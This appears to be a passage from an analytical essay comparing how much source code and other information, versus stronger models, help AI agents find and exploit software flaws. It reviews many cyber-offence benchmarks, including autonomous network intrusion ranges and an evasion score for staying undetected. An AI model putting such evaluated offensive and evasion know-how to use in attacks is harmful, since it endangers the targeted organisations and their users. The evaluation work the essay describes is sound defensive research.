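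Interaction also makes it hard to divide the credit between the two factors. Lewontin's example is a wall that two men build together. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall tells us nothing about who contributed more. In the table of complements, information alone adds 10 points and the strong model alone adds 20, but the two together add 60. The other 30 points come from combining them, so we can't credit those points to either factor alone.

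Statisticians have ways to divide the 60 points between the two factors. One is the Shapley value, which averages how much each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added. It gives 25 points to information and 35 to the model. But Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, says that the importance of a variable is not well defined, and can mean its contribution to either the level of an outcome or its spread. The Shapley value is also a poor guide for a defender who already has the strong model, since information would add 40 points for them, not 25.

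Whether two factors look like complements or substitutes can even depend on the scale. The log-odds formula has no interaction in log-odds, but it can have a large one in percentage points. If a defender has a 4% chance of winning, two levels of information would raise it to 18%, a better model to 17%, and both together to 50%, which is an interaction of +19 points. If the defender starts at 50%, the same improvements give 83%, 82% and 96%, and the interaction is −19 points. The factors look like complements in the hard contest and substitutes in the easier one, although b and c are the same in both. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, warns of such reversals and notes that researchers generally agree on using absolute differences for public health purposes. Percentage points also make sense for a defender with a budget, who cares about how many attacks succeed.

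### What the formula leaves out

In reality, a is unlikely to be 0. Landolt and colleagues start from the premise that attackers have less to do. An attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. If this made a equal to −1, a defender two levels ahead would win 65% of contests against an equal model, down from 83%, and 29% against a model one generation stronger, down from 52%.

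The formula also assumes that improvements cancel out if both sides get them. In Landolt and colleagues' game, giving both sides a better model doesn't help the defender and can hurt it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises an earlier analysis in which Garfinkel and Dafoe found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. When both sides invest little, the attacker will probably find a flaw that the defender has missed, but when they invest enough, the defender can find nearly all the flaws, provided that new code doesn't keep adding more.

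A better model may also help one side more than the other. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI agents attack and repair the same 209 publicly known vulnerabilities. In the same harness, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs, while GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs. If both sides had switched to GPT-5.5, attackers would have gained far more than defenders. Attack and repair had different pass conditions, however, so these scores don't show who would win a direct contest. In the study's five other test environments, which used flaws or variants without public solutions, repair scored higher than attack in two and lower in three, so a single value of b is unlikely to describe all the results.

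Real defenders also face many attacks. If the contests are independent, a defender who wins 83% of them has only about a 16% chance of winning ten in a row. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that an attack usually takes several steps, and each gives the defender a chance to notice it. If an intrusion takes five steps and the defender catches 20% of intruders at each step, only about a third of intruders will get through. The formula leaves out both effects, as well as the harness, computing budget and authority to act.

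For this dispute, the formula's most serious omission is any link between the model gap and the information gap. A stronger model might help an attacker steal source code or work out how a network is structured. If an attacker with a model one generation stronger uses it to gain one level of information, the defender's information lead shrinks from two levels to one, and the defender's chance of winning falls from 52% to 33%.

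## How much does extra information change what one model can do?

The most direct way to measure the value of information is to give one model the same task twice, with the same tools and budget, and tell it more the second time. Any consistent difference in the results then comes from the information. Several research groups ran experiments like this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with attack tasks. Agents usually did better when they knew more, but the gain depended heavily on which facts they had.

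### With and without the source code

David and Gervais made the cleanest comparison, testing agents on 20 deliberately vulnerable services. Agents produced a confirmed finding in 67.0% of runs with the source code and 32.7% of runs without it, so having the code multiplied the odds of success by about four. A finding counted as confirmed if the agent named the right type of flaw and an automatic check showed that its exploit worked.

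The choice of model made much less difference than access to source code, which added 34 points to the success rate. Averaged over runs with and without source code, Kimi K2 succeeded 52.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 50.0% and Claude Opus 4 47.5%, a spread of 4.5 points. But the three models were similar in ability, so this result provides little evidence about how much difference a much stronger model would make.

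Source code also helps much more with some flaws than with others, which the averages don't show. One of the 20 services shows people accounts that aren't theirs, which is nearly the same mistake as in the wholesaler's application. Agents confirmed this flaw in 11 of 15 runs with the source code and in 10 of 15 without it. An agent can guess that such a mistake exists and check with a few requests, so the code adds little. Another service has a privileged password written into its code. Agents found that flaw in 11 of 15 runs with the source code and in none without it, because from outside they would have had to guess the password.

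Ten of the services were web applications and ten were compiled programs. Source code raised the success rate from 61% to 88% on the web applications and from 5% to 46% on the compiled programs.

Even with source code, agents could not exploit some of the flaws they identified. Two of the compiled programs contained memory errors that agents correctly named in all 15 runs with source code, but no agent produced a working exploit for either. Across all 20 services, agents with source code named the right type of flaw in 83.3% of runs and also proved it in 67.0%.

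In this experiment, adding agents partly substituted for having the source code. Without the code, a single agent succeeded in 33.3% of runs and a team of three independent agents in 53.3%. With the code, the single agent succeeded in 68.3% and the team in 75.0%. The two extra agents thus raised the success rate by 20 percentage points without the code and by about 7 with it. These estimates are rough because the experiment covered only 20 services, and the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gain runs from 8 to 33 points.

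A bigger reason for caution is that each service has only 15 to 44 lines of code. An agent can read a whole program at once, whereas the wholesaler's AI has to find the invoice page among forty thousand files. Source code could therefore be less useful in a real company, because the AI may never open the right file, or more useful, because an outsider would also have far more to search through.

David and Gervais ran a separate 60-run pilot on two larger services, of 10,475 and 12,860 lines. Each had one flaw surrounded by a lot of distracting code. Agents with source access received all the code, about 113,000 tokens for one service and 153,000 for the other. David and Gervais wanted to check whether the ranking of the five ways of organising agents holds up with very long inputs, but they consider two services too few to change their main conclusions. The pilot didn't include short versions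 of the two services, so it couldn't measure how much the distracting code hurt the agents' performance.

### Tests on real companies' applications

The sevenfold difference in serious flaws that Shah reported comes from more than 1,000 tests Aikido ran on real applications, which resemble the wholesaler's much more than tiny practice services do. Brown reports in *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* that white-box tests needed 15 agent launches per finding and grey-box tests needed 31. The comparison doesn't include pure black-box tests, where the gap might be larger.

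Brown reports the biggest differences for flaws in access control and login logic, and for server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf. Only the white-box tests found SSRF flaws. However, *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes 12 SSRF flaws that a tester can discover and exploit from outside, so Brown's statement that such flaws are invisible without source code is too strong as a general claim.

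The main weakness of Aikido's comparison is that customers choose which kind of test they get. Brown advises them to decide partly by how critical the application is, so the white-box tests probably cover different applications from the grey-box ones. The sevenfold difference exaggerates the value of source code if companies mostly share the code of large, complicated systems with many flaws, and understates it if the companies that share their code are the most careful and have fewer flaws to find.

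The two kinds of test may also differ in effort. White-box tests used 15 launches per finding, while the other tests used 31. If white-box tests found about seven times as many flaws of every severity, they would have used more than three times as many launches in total. Some of the extra findings might then come from the extra work, although an agent with source code may have more leads worth following.

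A smaller test avoided the problem of customer choice. Aikido paid the security firm Doyensec to compare its product, which reads source code, with XBOW, a rival that tests from outside. Doyensec picked two open-source applications at random and spent the same amount on each product. Aikido's product found nine serious flaws and XBOW found five. On one of the applications, XBOW confirmed more flaws overall, 24 against 17, according to the competing vendor Hacktron. The products differ in more than access to code, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of information either. But Aikido's product found 49 flaws in total and XBOW found 31, and only three were the same, so a tester with source code evidently misses some flaws that an outsider would find.

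### Telling the agent where to look

Source code is information about a system. Researchers have also tested what happens when they give agents information about the flaw itself.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built their benchmark from 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched version. It has the source code at every level, and each level adds something to the one before. These are the results for the model GPT-4.1 in the OpenHands harness:

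| Level | What the agent receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vulnerable program's source code | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a written description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also a trace showing where in the code the crash happens | 13.1% |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched source code | 17.1% |

Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* also gives 9.4% for level 1. The figures for levels 2 and 3 are less certain because they come from Papernotes' *CyberGym*, a summary that misnames the model.

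Some of the improvement from level 0 to level 1 comes from the agent learning which flaw will earn the point. At level 0, the agent has to trigger one particular flaw without knowing which one the benchmark counts. If it finds a different flaw that the patch didn't fix, the run counts as a failure, even though a company looking for holes in its own software would be happy to find that flaw too. Wang and colleagues observed that agents at level 0 found slightly more of these other flaws.

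The success rates are also old. In April 2026 Mythos scored 83.1% at level 1, and several companies have since claimed more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst. Most developers still publish only level 1 results. Without level 0 scores to compare, it is hard to say how much the description helps the best current models.

A study of much weaker models suggests that, once agents have the description, they may struggle more to trigger the flaw than to find it. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of models small enough to run on a single graphics card, using ten CyberGym tasks at level 1. In nearly all the runs they examined, including the failures, the agent named the right function and correctly guessed what was wrong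 with it. Runs succeeded when the agent could turn that guess into a working input, so a better description of the flaw's location wouldn't have helped the failed runs much.

A model also needs some minimum skill to exploit a known flaw. García-Carrasco and colleagues report that in 2024, Fang and colleagues found GPT-4 could exploit most of the known vulnerabilities in their test, while all eight open models failed on every one. Two years later, even the smallest model in García-Carrasco's experiment solved most of the six easier tasks, but only the larger models could solve the hardest.

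### A list of weak pages and a map of the network

Liu and colleagues used similar levels of information in AgentCyberRange, which covers two stages of an attack. In the web stage, agents look for 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, without the source code. At level 0, they get only the application's address. Level 1 adds the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and level 2 adds the type of flaw on each page.

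In the network stage, agents start from an entry point and try to take over as many machines as they can in eight practice company networks. Level 0 gives them only the entry point and level 1 adds a map of the network. Level 2 adds specific weaknesses, such as known vulnerabilities on particular machines or the location of leaked passwords. The table shows average success rates over three attempts:

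| Model | Web, level 0 | Web, level 1 | Web, level 2 | Network, level 0 | Network, level 1 | Network, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 14.6% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
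| Kimi K2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |
| Average | 10.4% | 19.3% | 20.4% | 14.8% | 13.9% | 23.0% |

The network figures for Claude leave out 12 runs in which the model refused to attack.

Knowing which pages were vulnerable nearly doubled the average success rate in the web stage, while knowing the type of flaw added only about one point. Liu and colleagues say this is because agents tend to stay on the obvious pages and miss those a user reaches only after several steps. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two steps from the starting page, but only 11% of those six steps away. Once an agent has the right page, it can often work out the type of flaw by trial and error.

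The network map added nothing on average. This is surprising under the context thesis, since a network map is a standard example of what defenders know and attackers don't. But 113 of the 156 machines in these networks weren't on the intended attack route, and the map didn't show which ones mattered. Agents wasted many steps on machines with nothing to exploit. In one range, they broke into an internal wiki but didn't search it for the passwords that would have taken them further, a mistake that a map doesn't fix.

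A defender starts with information about its system, such as source code and a network map, but it normally doesn't have a list of its vulnerable pages, because it would fix them. The large gain in the web stage therefore shows the value of knowing the flaws that both sides are searching for, and is only weak evidence about the value of the defender's head start. The network hints are a partial exception, because many companies keep lists of machines with known flaws that they haven't patched yet. An attacker who obtained such a list would have something close to level 2.

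### Giving the agent the patched program

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks that provided compiled programs without source code. Each task normally included both a vulnerable and a patched version of a program. To measure how much the patched version helped, the researchers ran OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.6 on 20 tasks with and without it.

With only the vulnerable version, the agent reproduced the crash in 55% of tasks and wrote a working exploit in 10%. With both versions, it reproduced the crash in 90% and wrote a working exploit in 25%. The average cost per task fell from about $37 to $31, so higher spending doesn't explain the improvement.

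An agent that has the patched version can compare it with the old one to see what the developers changed, which often leads it straight to the flaw. It can also test an input on both versions before submitting it, to check that only the old one crashes. Wijayadi and colleagues read the records of all 26 successful exploits by Codex and Claude in their main experiment. In 17 of them, differences between the versions pointed to the flaw that the agent then exploited. In another seven, the comparison influenced the search less directly. Sometimes the agent decided that the patched flaw was too weak to be useful and looked for a better one in the old version.

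Written descriptions of the flaw were much less reliable. On 50 tasks, Kimi K3 reproduced 64% of crashes without a description and 70% with one, but Codex fell from 90% to 86%. The agents presumably had both versions of the program in these runs, so the descriptions may have contained little that they couldn't work out by comparing them. If so, the result shows only that descriptions add little for an agent that already has a better source of the same information.

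The samples are small, so a change of four points on 50 tasks is only two tasks, and the increase in exploits from 10% to 25% is three. Results also varied between runs. When Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks, a single run reproduced the crash 68.3% of the time on average, while at least one of the three runs reproduced it on 90% of the tasks. The rise from 55% to 90% is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the true effect could be considerably smaller.

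Reasoning effort mattered at least as much as information on the same 20 tasks. Codex had both versions of the program each time, but it reproduced 18 crashes with maximum reasoning and only six with reasoning switched off.

### When more input doesn't help

If long or messy input makes a model worse, some of the defender's advantage disappears. There are signs of this in CyberGym. Wang and colleagues describe failed runs in which an agent printed a very large file or listed everything in a folder, and the output filled the model's context window and caused errors. A company could easily create the same problem by connecting its AI to every log it owns.

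Agents also spent a lot of time looking for files. In two of the four harnesses that Wang and colleagues tested, more than a quarter of all commands only listed the contents of folders. The researchers suggest giving agents the file structure at the start, along with better search tools. This would improve the context without adding new facts about the program.

GPT-4.1 ran an average of 31.7 simple search commands per task at level 0 and 22.1 at level 2, where it had the location of the crash. At level 3, which adds the patch and a second copy of the source code, the average rose to 27.2. The agent apparently had more to search through, but its success rate still went up.

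Some models in AgentCyberRange scored lower when they had more information. Claude's success rate in the network stage fell from 15.0% to 10.6% when it had the map, and Kimi's in the web stage fell from 12.1% to 10.0% when it was told the types of flaw. I wouldn't put much weight on drops of this size as evidence that the hints distracted the models, because Liu and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs with identical information.

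None of these experiments measured how much worse an agent does when given an old network map or a false description, so the evidence that bad context hurts security agents is weaker than the evidence that good context helps them. The experiments do show that a small amount of relevant information can help more than a large amount of general information. The complete network map did not help the average agent, but a list of the weaknesses on that map raised its success rate by more than half.

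### From attack to defence

Nearly all of these tasks end with an exploit or a crash, so they measure offensive work. The results apply best to defenders when they are looking for flaws, because attackers and defenders begin that task in much the same way. García-Carrasco and colleagues compare CyberGym's level 1 to a developer's task of reproducing a problem from the code and a bug report.

The information advantage may be larger for defenders than the headline figures show. The wholesaler can fix its invoice page as soon as its AI points out the missing check, but an intruder needs a working exploit. In David and Gervais's experiment, agents with source code named the right type of flaw in 83.3% of runs, while agents without it produced a confirmed exploit in 32.7%. By those measures, a defender leads an attacker with the same models by about 51 percentage points. But the defender has to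 find every serious flaw, while the attacker needs only one, and staff have to verify any warning that comes without proof.

The results carry over less well to patching, which some agents already do much better than exploiting. In a benchmark that Stanford AI Lab describes, OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of vulnerabilities but exploited only 32.5%, and Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Extra information can't add 34 points when an agent already patches 90% of vulnerabilities.

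Comparing compiled programs can also help defenders. Wijayadi and colleagues point out that a company could use it to examine software from a supplier that won't share its source code, or to decide which updates to install first. But attackers get the same information from a published patch, so defenders aren't the only ones who benefit.

The network map result is harder to apply to defenders. An intruder uses a map to choose the next machine to attack, while a defender might use it to decide which machine to disconnect without stopping deliveries. The map's failure to help attackers is therefore weak evidence about whether it would help defenders. These experiments also didn't vary access to logs, business rules or a record of normal activity, which a defender's AI needs to detect intrusions.

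## Can a stronger model make up for missing information?

An agent usually does better with source code than without it. If the strong form of the capability thesis is right, a good enough model without the code should still beat a weaker model that has it. Testing this requires changing the model while keeping the information the same, and then comparing a strong model given little information with a weak one given more.

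### A newer model without the source code

XBOW has come closest to running this test. The company runs its agents on vulnerable versions of open-source applications and measures the miss rate, the share of known vulnerabilities that the agents fail to find. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reported miss rates of 40% for GPT-5, 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 also did better without source code than GPT-5 did with it. This is the most direct evidence so far that a stronger model can make up for missing information. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so on this test about eight months of model progress helped more than access to the code.

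If the wholesaler's AI runs GPT-5 with the source code and an intruder's AI runs GPT-5.5 without it, XBOW's evidence suggests that the intruder's AI would find more of the flaws. But if the wholesaler also upgrades to GPT-5.5, it regains the lead, because GPT-5.5 improved so much with source code that Ziegler said it had "effectively killed our benchmark". The result is therefore a problem mainly for defenders whose models are older than the attackers'.

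Ziegler doesn't give separate miss rates with and without source code, or the number of applications in the test. GPT-5.5's lead over the better-informed GPT-5 could therefore be one flaw or dozens. XBOW also sells testing from the outside, so it benefits if customers believe that a good model needs little help. It repeated the finding in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) when it added GPT-5.5 to its product, but gave no further detail on access. Ford added that model capability alone is "never the whole story", and XBOW benefits if customers believe that too, because it sells a harness.

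A bigger problem is that these applications are open source. GPT-5.5 may have seen their code, or reports of the flaws it was looking for, during training. An agent without source access could then recognise the application and recall its flaws. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the company removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions to a different set of coding tasks because the model had recalled the public fix. Such recall can help an attacker when the target runs public software, but not when the code is private, as the wholesaler's is.

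### What source code adds to a stronger model

XBOW also tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had given to a limited group of organisations, and published the results in May 2026. Each model could take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, and passed only if it proved it could exploit the flaw on a running site. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 without source code and 55% fewer with it.

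A stronger model seems to gain more when it has the code, which would make capability and information complements. But these are relative cuts, and the answer can change in percentage points. Ziegler doesn't give the underlying miss rates, so suppose that Opus 4.6 missed 30% of vulnerabilities without source code and 10% with it:

| | Missed without source code | Missed with source code | Reduction from having the code |
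|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (invented) | 30.0% | 10.0% | 20.0 points |
| Mythos Preview (calculated) | 17.4% | 4.5% | 12.9 points |
| Reduction from the better model | 12.6 points | 5.5 points | |

With these numbers, the better model raises the share of flaws found by 12.6 points without the code and by only 5.5 with it. The interaction is −7.1 points, so a better model and access to the code are substitutes. If the wholesaler had 100 flaws, switching to Mythos Preview would uncover about 13 more without the code, but only five or six more with it, because Opus 4.6 would already have found 90.

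Given XBOW's two percentages, source code would lower a stronger model's miss rate by more percentage points than a weaker model's only if it cut Opus 4.6's misses by less than about 24%. It probably cut them by more, since source code cut misses by about half in David and Gervais's experiment, although that experiment used other models and much smaller programs. XBOW's result is therefore compatible with source code mattering less as models improve, even though the larger relative cut seems to suggest the opposite.

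XBOW also tested the agent with only the code and no running site. Removing the site hurt performance more than removing the code, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. Mythos Preview's performance fell less than the other models' did. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since it is hard to prove that an exploit works on a site you can't reach. The wholesaler could fix its invoice page without such proof. But anyone on the internet can probe the wholesaler's site, so an intruder already has what may be the more useful kind of access.

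XBOW gave Mythos Preview and an Opus model the same number of actions, although Anthropic said Mythos Preview would cost five times as much. When Ziegler compared models at equal running cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best, because a cheaper model could run longer. An attacker without the strongest model can therefore make up some of the difference by spending more on a weaker one.

In one of XBOW's tests, the stronger model, Mythos Preview, was worse than Opus 4.6 at filling in missing information. XBOW gave the models borderline cases and asked whether each script was safe to run against a customer's site. Mythos Preview judged 77.8% correctly and Opus 4.6 judged 81.2%. Mythos Preview tended to follow the letter of the rules, while Opus 4.6 followed their spirit. The same tendency could cause trouble with unwritten business rules, such as the wholesaler's arrangement with accounting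 firms.

### Writing exploits from the same information

XBOW's tests require models to find a flaw and exploit it. Several other tests give every model the flaw and require only the exploit, so the models have equal and nearly complete information. Their results in these tests differ enormously.

One example is Firefox 147, a test that Anthropic developed from its work with Mozilla. According to a summary of the set-up, also titled *Firefox 147*, the model receives 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

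*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two larger tests that Anthropic ran with academic researchers. One of them, ExploitGym, contains 898 known vulnerabilities and gives the model the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The designers estimate that only 60–70% of the 898 can be exploited this way, so many of the remaining flaws may be impossible for any model.

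ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives the model the patch that fixed each one. All the models could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview took full control of the V8 process in 21 cases. No other model did so with the standard harness, though one did twice with a proprietary harness.

These results show that information can't replace capability when the exploit is hard to write. The weaker models had the flaw's location, the developers' fix and the surrounding code, and they still failed. XBOW's web applications are different, since many web flaws are easy to exploit once found. On those applications, a strong model can make up for missing source code by guessing and testing.

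Memory could again explain part of the gap, because all of these flaws were public, but it can't explain all of it. Cheng and colleagues also used 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, all reported after every model's training data ended. Each model had the contract's code. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model.

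### Has finding flaws improved as much?

Anthropic also ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, without telling them about any flaw, and graded the worst crash from each run by severity. Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes of the mildest kind, about 100 of the second and one of the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, at least twice as many as Opus 4.6. At the most severe grade, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took complete control of none.

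The stronger model found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans Carlini and colleagues had no working remote exploit, because the system's layered protections held. One of the researchers the Ptaceks consulted had expected those protections to hold.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It was less clear to Epoch AI whether Mythos Preview finds many more flaws on a fixed budget, because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and the startup AISLE says that even small models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic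 showcased.

Mozilla's scan with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, while Mythos Preview identified 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. The twelvefold increase doesn't measure the effect of the model alone, because the browser versions were different and the effort may have been too. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had reportedly checked the same code already.

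Anthropic's evidence also doesn't show how often its model raises false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares the published successes to a highlight reel, since nobody outside the company knows how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Outside reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but the company had already filtered those reports. The gap matters more to defenders because they have to pay someone to check whether a flaw is real, while attackers find out that it isn't when the exploit fails.

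### Getting the source back from a compiled program

Models can produce missing information as well as work around it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview compiled programs without source code, and it reconstructed plausible source code for them. They then had the model search for flaws using both the reconstruction and the original program. It found vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including flaws that gave full control of smartphones. None of these had a public fix at the time, so outsiders couldn't check them.

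Here a stronger model can work out information it wasn't given, which narrows the information gap between the two sides without anybody stealing anything. The Ptaceks predicted this when they called closed source a flimsy defence. A lot of software is affected. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) counts 1,635 vulnerabilities in a leading catalogue of those that attackers have used, and 46.5% of them come from vendors who don't release source code.

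SRE-Bench tests how well models understand such programs. Its designers wrote 19 programs from scratch, because a model that recognises a public program would be showing its memory, as DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* points out. They compiled these into 262 versions, many with added protections that make a program harder to analyse, and set six tasks for each. All the agents got the same professional tools. This table shows the average number of tasks completed out of six:

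| Type of program | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network protocols | 4.42 | 3.00 | 1.42 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| File formats | 4.16 | 1.61 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Games | 3.52 | 2.28 | 1.34 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Malware | 2.06 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Firmware (six versions only) | 5.00 | 4.67 | 3.17 | 2.00 | 0.83 |

Some models can therefore extract far more information than others from the same compiled program. GPT-5.6 Sol completed about three times as many network protocol tasks as GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2 completed hardly any. Spending more didn't close the gap, although it had in XBOW's test. Vals AI found that the most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that the agent never figured out.

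This skill is improving quickly. In August 2026, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, which introduced SRE-Bench, concluded that agents still struggled with compiled programs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four in the company's own tests, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

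Defenders gain from this too, because malware usually reaches them in compiled form and they have to reconstruct the source code that the attacker already has. But reconstruction requires a copy of the program, which an intruder doesn't have in the wholesaler's case.

### Networks with no one watching

An intruder inside a company's network has no map and has to discover the machines one by one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models do this in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Every model starts with the same access and objective.

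AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement over earlier models on these multi-step attacks. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the corporate range, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No other model had finished "Cooling Tower". GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

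Stronger models may be better at discovering the layout of a network, but a model that stalls doesn't necessarily lack information. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that a model can stall because it lacks the skill for one step or can't keep up a long plan. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model can probe freely, whereas in a real network each probe might give the intruder away.

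Later models have continued the trend. The security company Irregular runs CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and told Epoch AI that scores from different developers are comparable. Epoch AI lists scores of 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

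Irregular also gave both OpenAI models 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Each challenge had a goal but no planted flaw and no hint of where to look. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In one, Astra took apart the relevant software on an up-to-date phone and found a way for an app to change text messages that it only had permission to read. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

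There is little evidence on the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 November 2026. The company reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at discovering vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). In late November, AISI listed no range results for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Nobody seems to have published a test of these models with and without source code, so XBOW's central finding still rests on a comparison from April.

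One of Irregular's results suggests that a stronger model may not be able to find out what it needs without being detected. On Irregular's short, self-contained tasks, Astra scored 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion (staying undetected), it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. The set has only 22 tasks, so the evasion score depends on a handful of them. If that score is representative, newer models have become much better at getting information out of a target but no better at doing so unnoticed.

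## Did small models match Mythos once they were shown the right code?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it presented the flaws the model had found as evidence of a leap in capability. Within two days, AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, replied that much weaker models could spot some of the same flaws when shown the right piece of code. If AISLE is right, well-chosen context can make up for a weaker model, at least in detecting flaws.

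In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, took two of the published flaws and cut out the function that contains each one. A function is a named block of code that does one job, often in only a few dozen lines. Fort gave each function to eight small or cheap models in a single request. The models had no tools and couldn't run the code, but the requests explained what the code was for, and some included hints about what to look for.

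### Eight models and two functions

The first flaw is in FreeBSD, a free operating system common on servers. It is a well-known type of mistake, in which a function copies data from a network request into a 128-byte space without checking that the data will fit. All eight models found it, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. FreeBSD published its fix on 26 March 2026, so older models such as DeepSeek R1 can't have learned about the flaw in training.

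The second flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, is much subtler. The code receives messages that list which data has arrived, but it doesn't check where each listed range starts. According to Carlini and colleagues, that omission is usually harmless. It becomes dangerous only because the code compares numbers incorrectly when they are extremely far apart, an error known as wraparound. The wrong result sends the program to a line it should never reach, where it writes to an empty address and crashes the machine.

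Fort graded the eight answers on this flaw from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, an open model, worked out the whole chain and proposed essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

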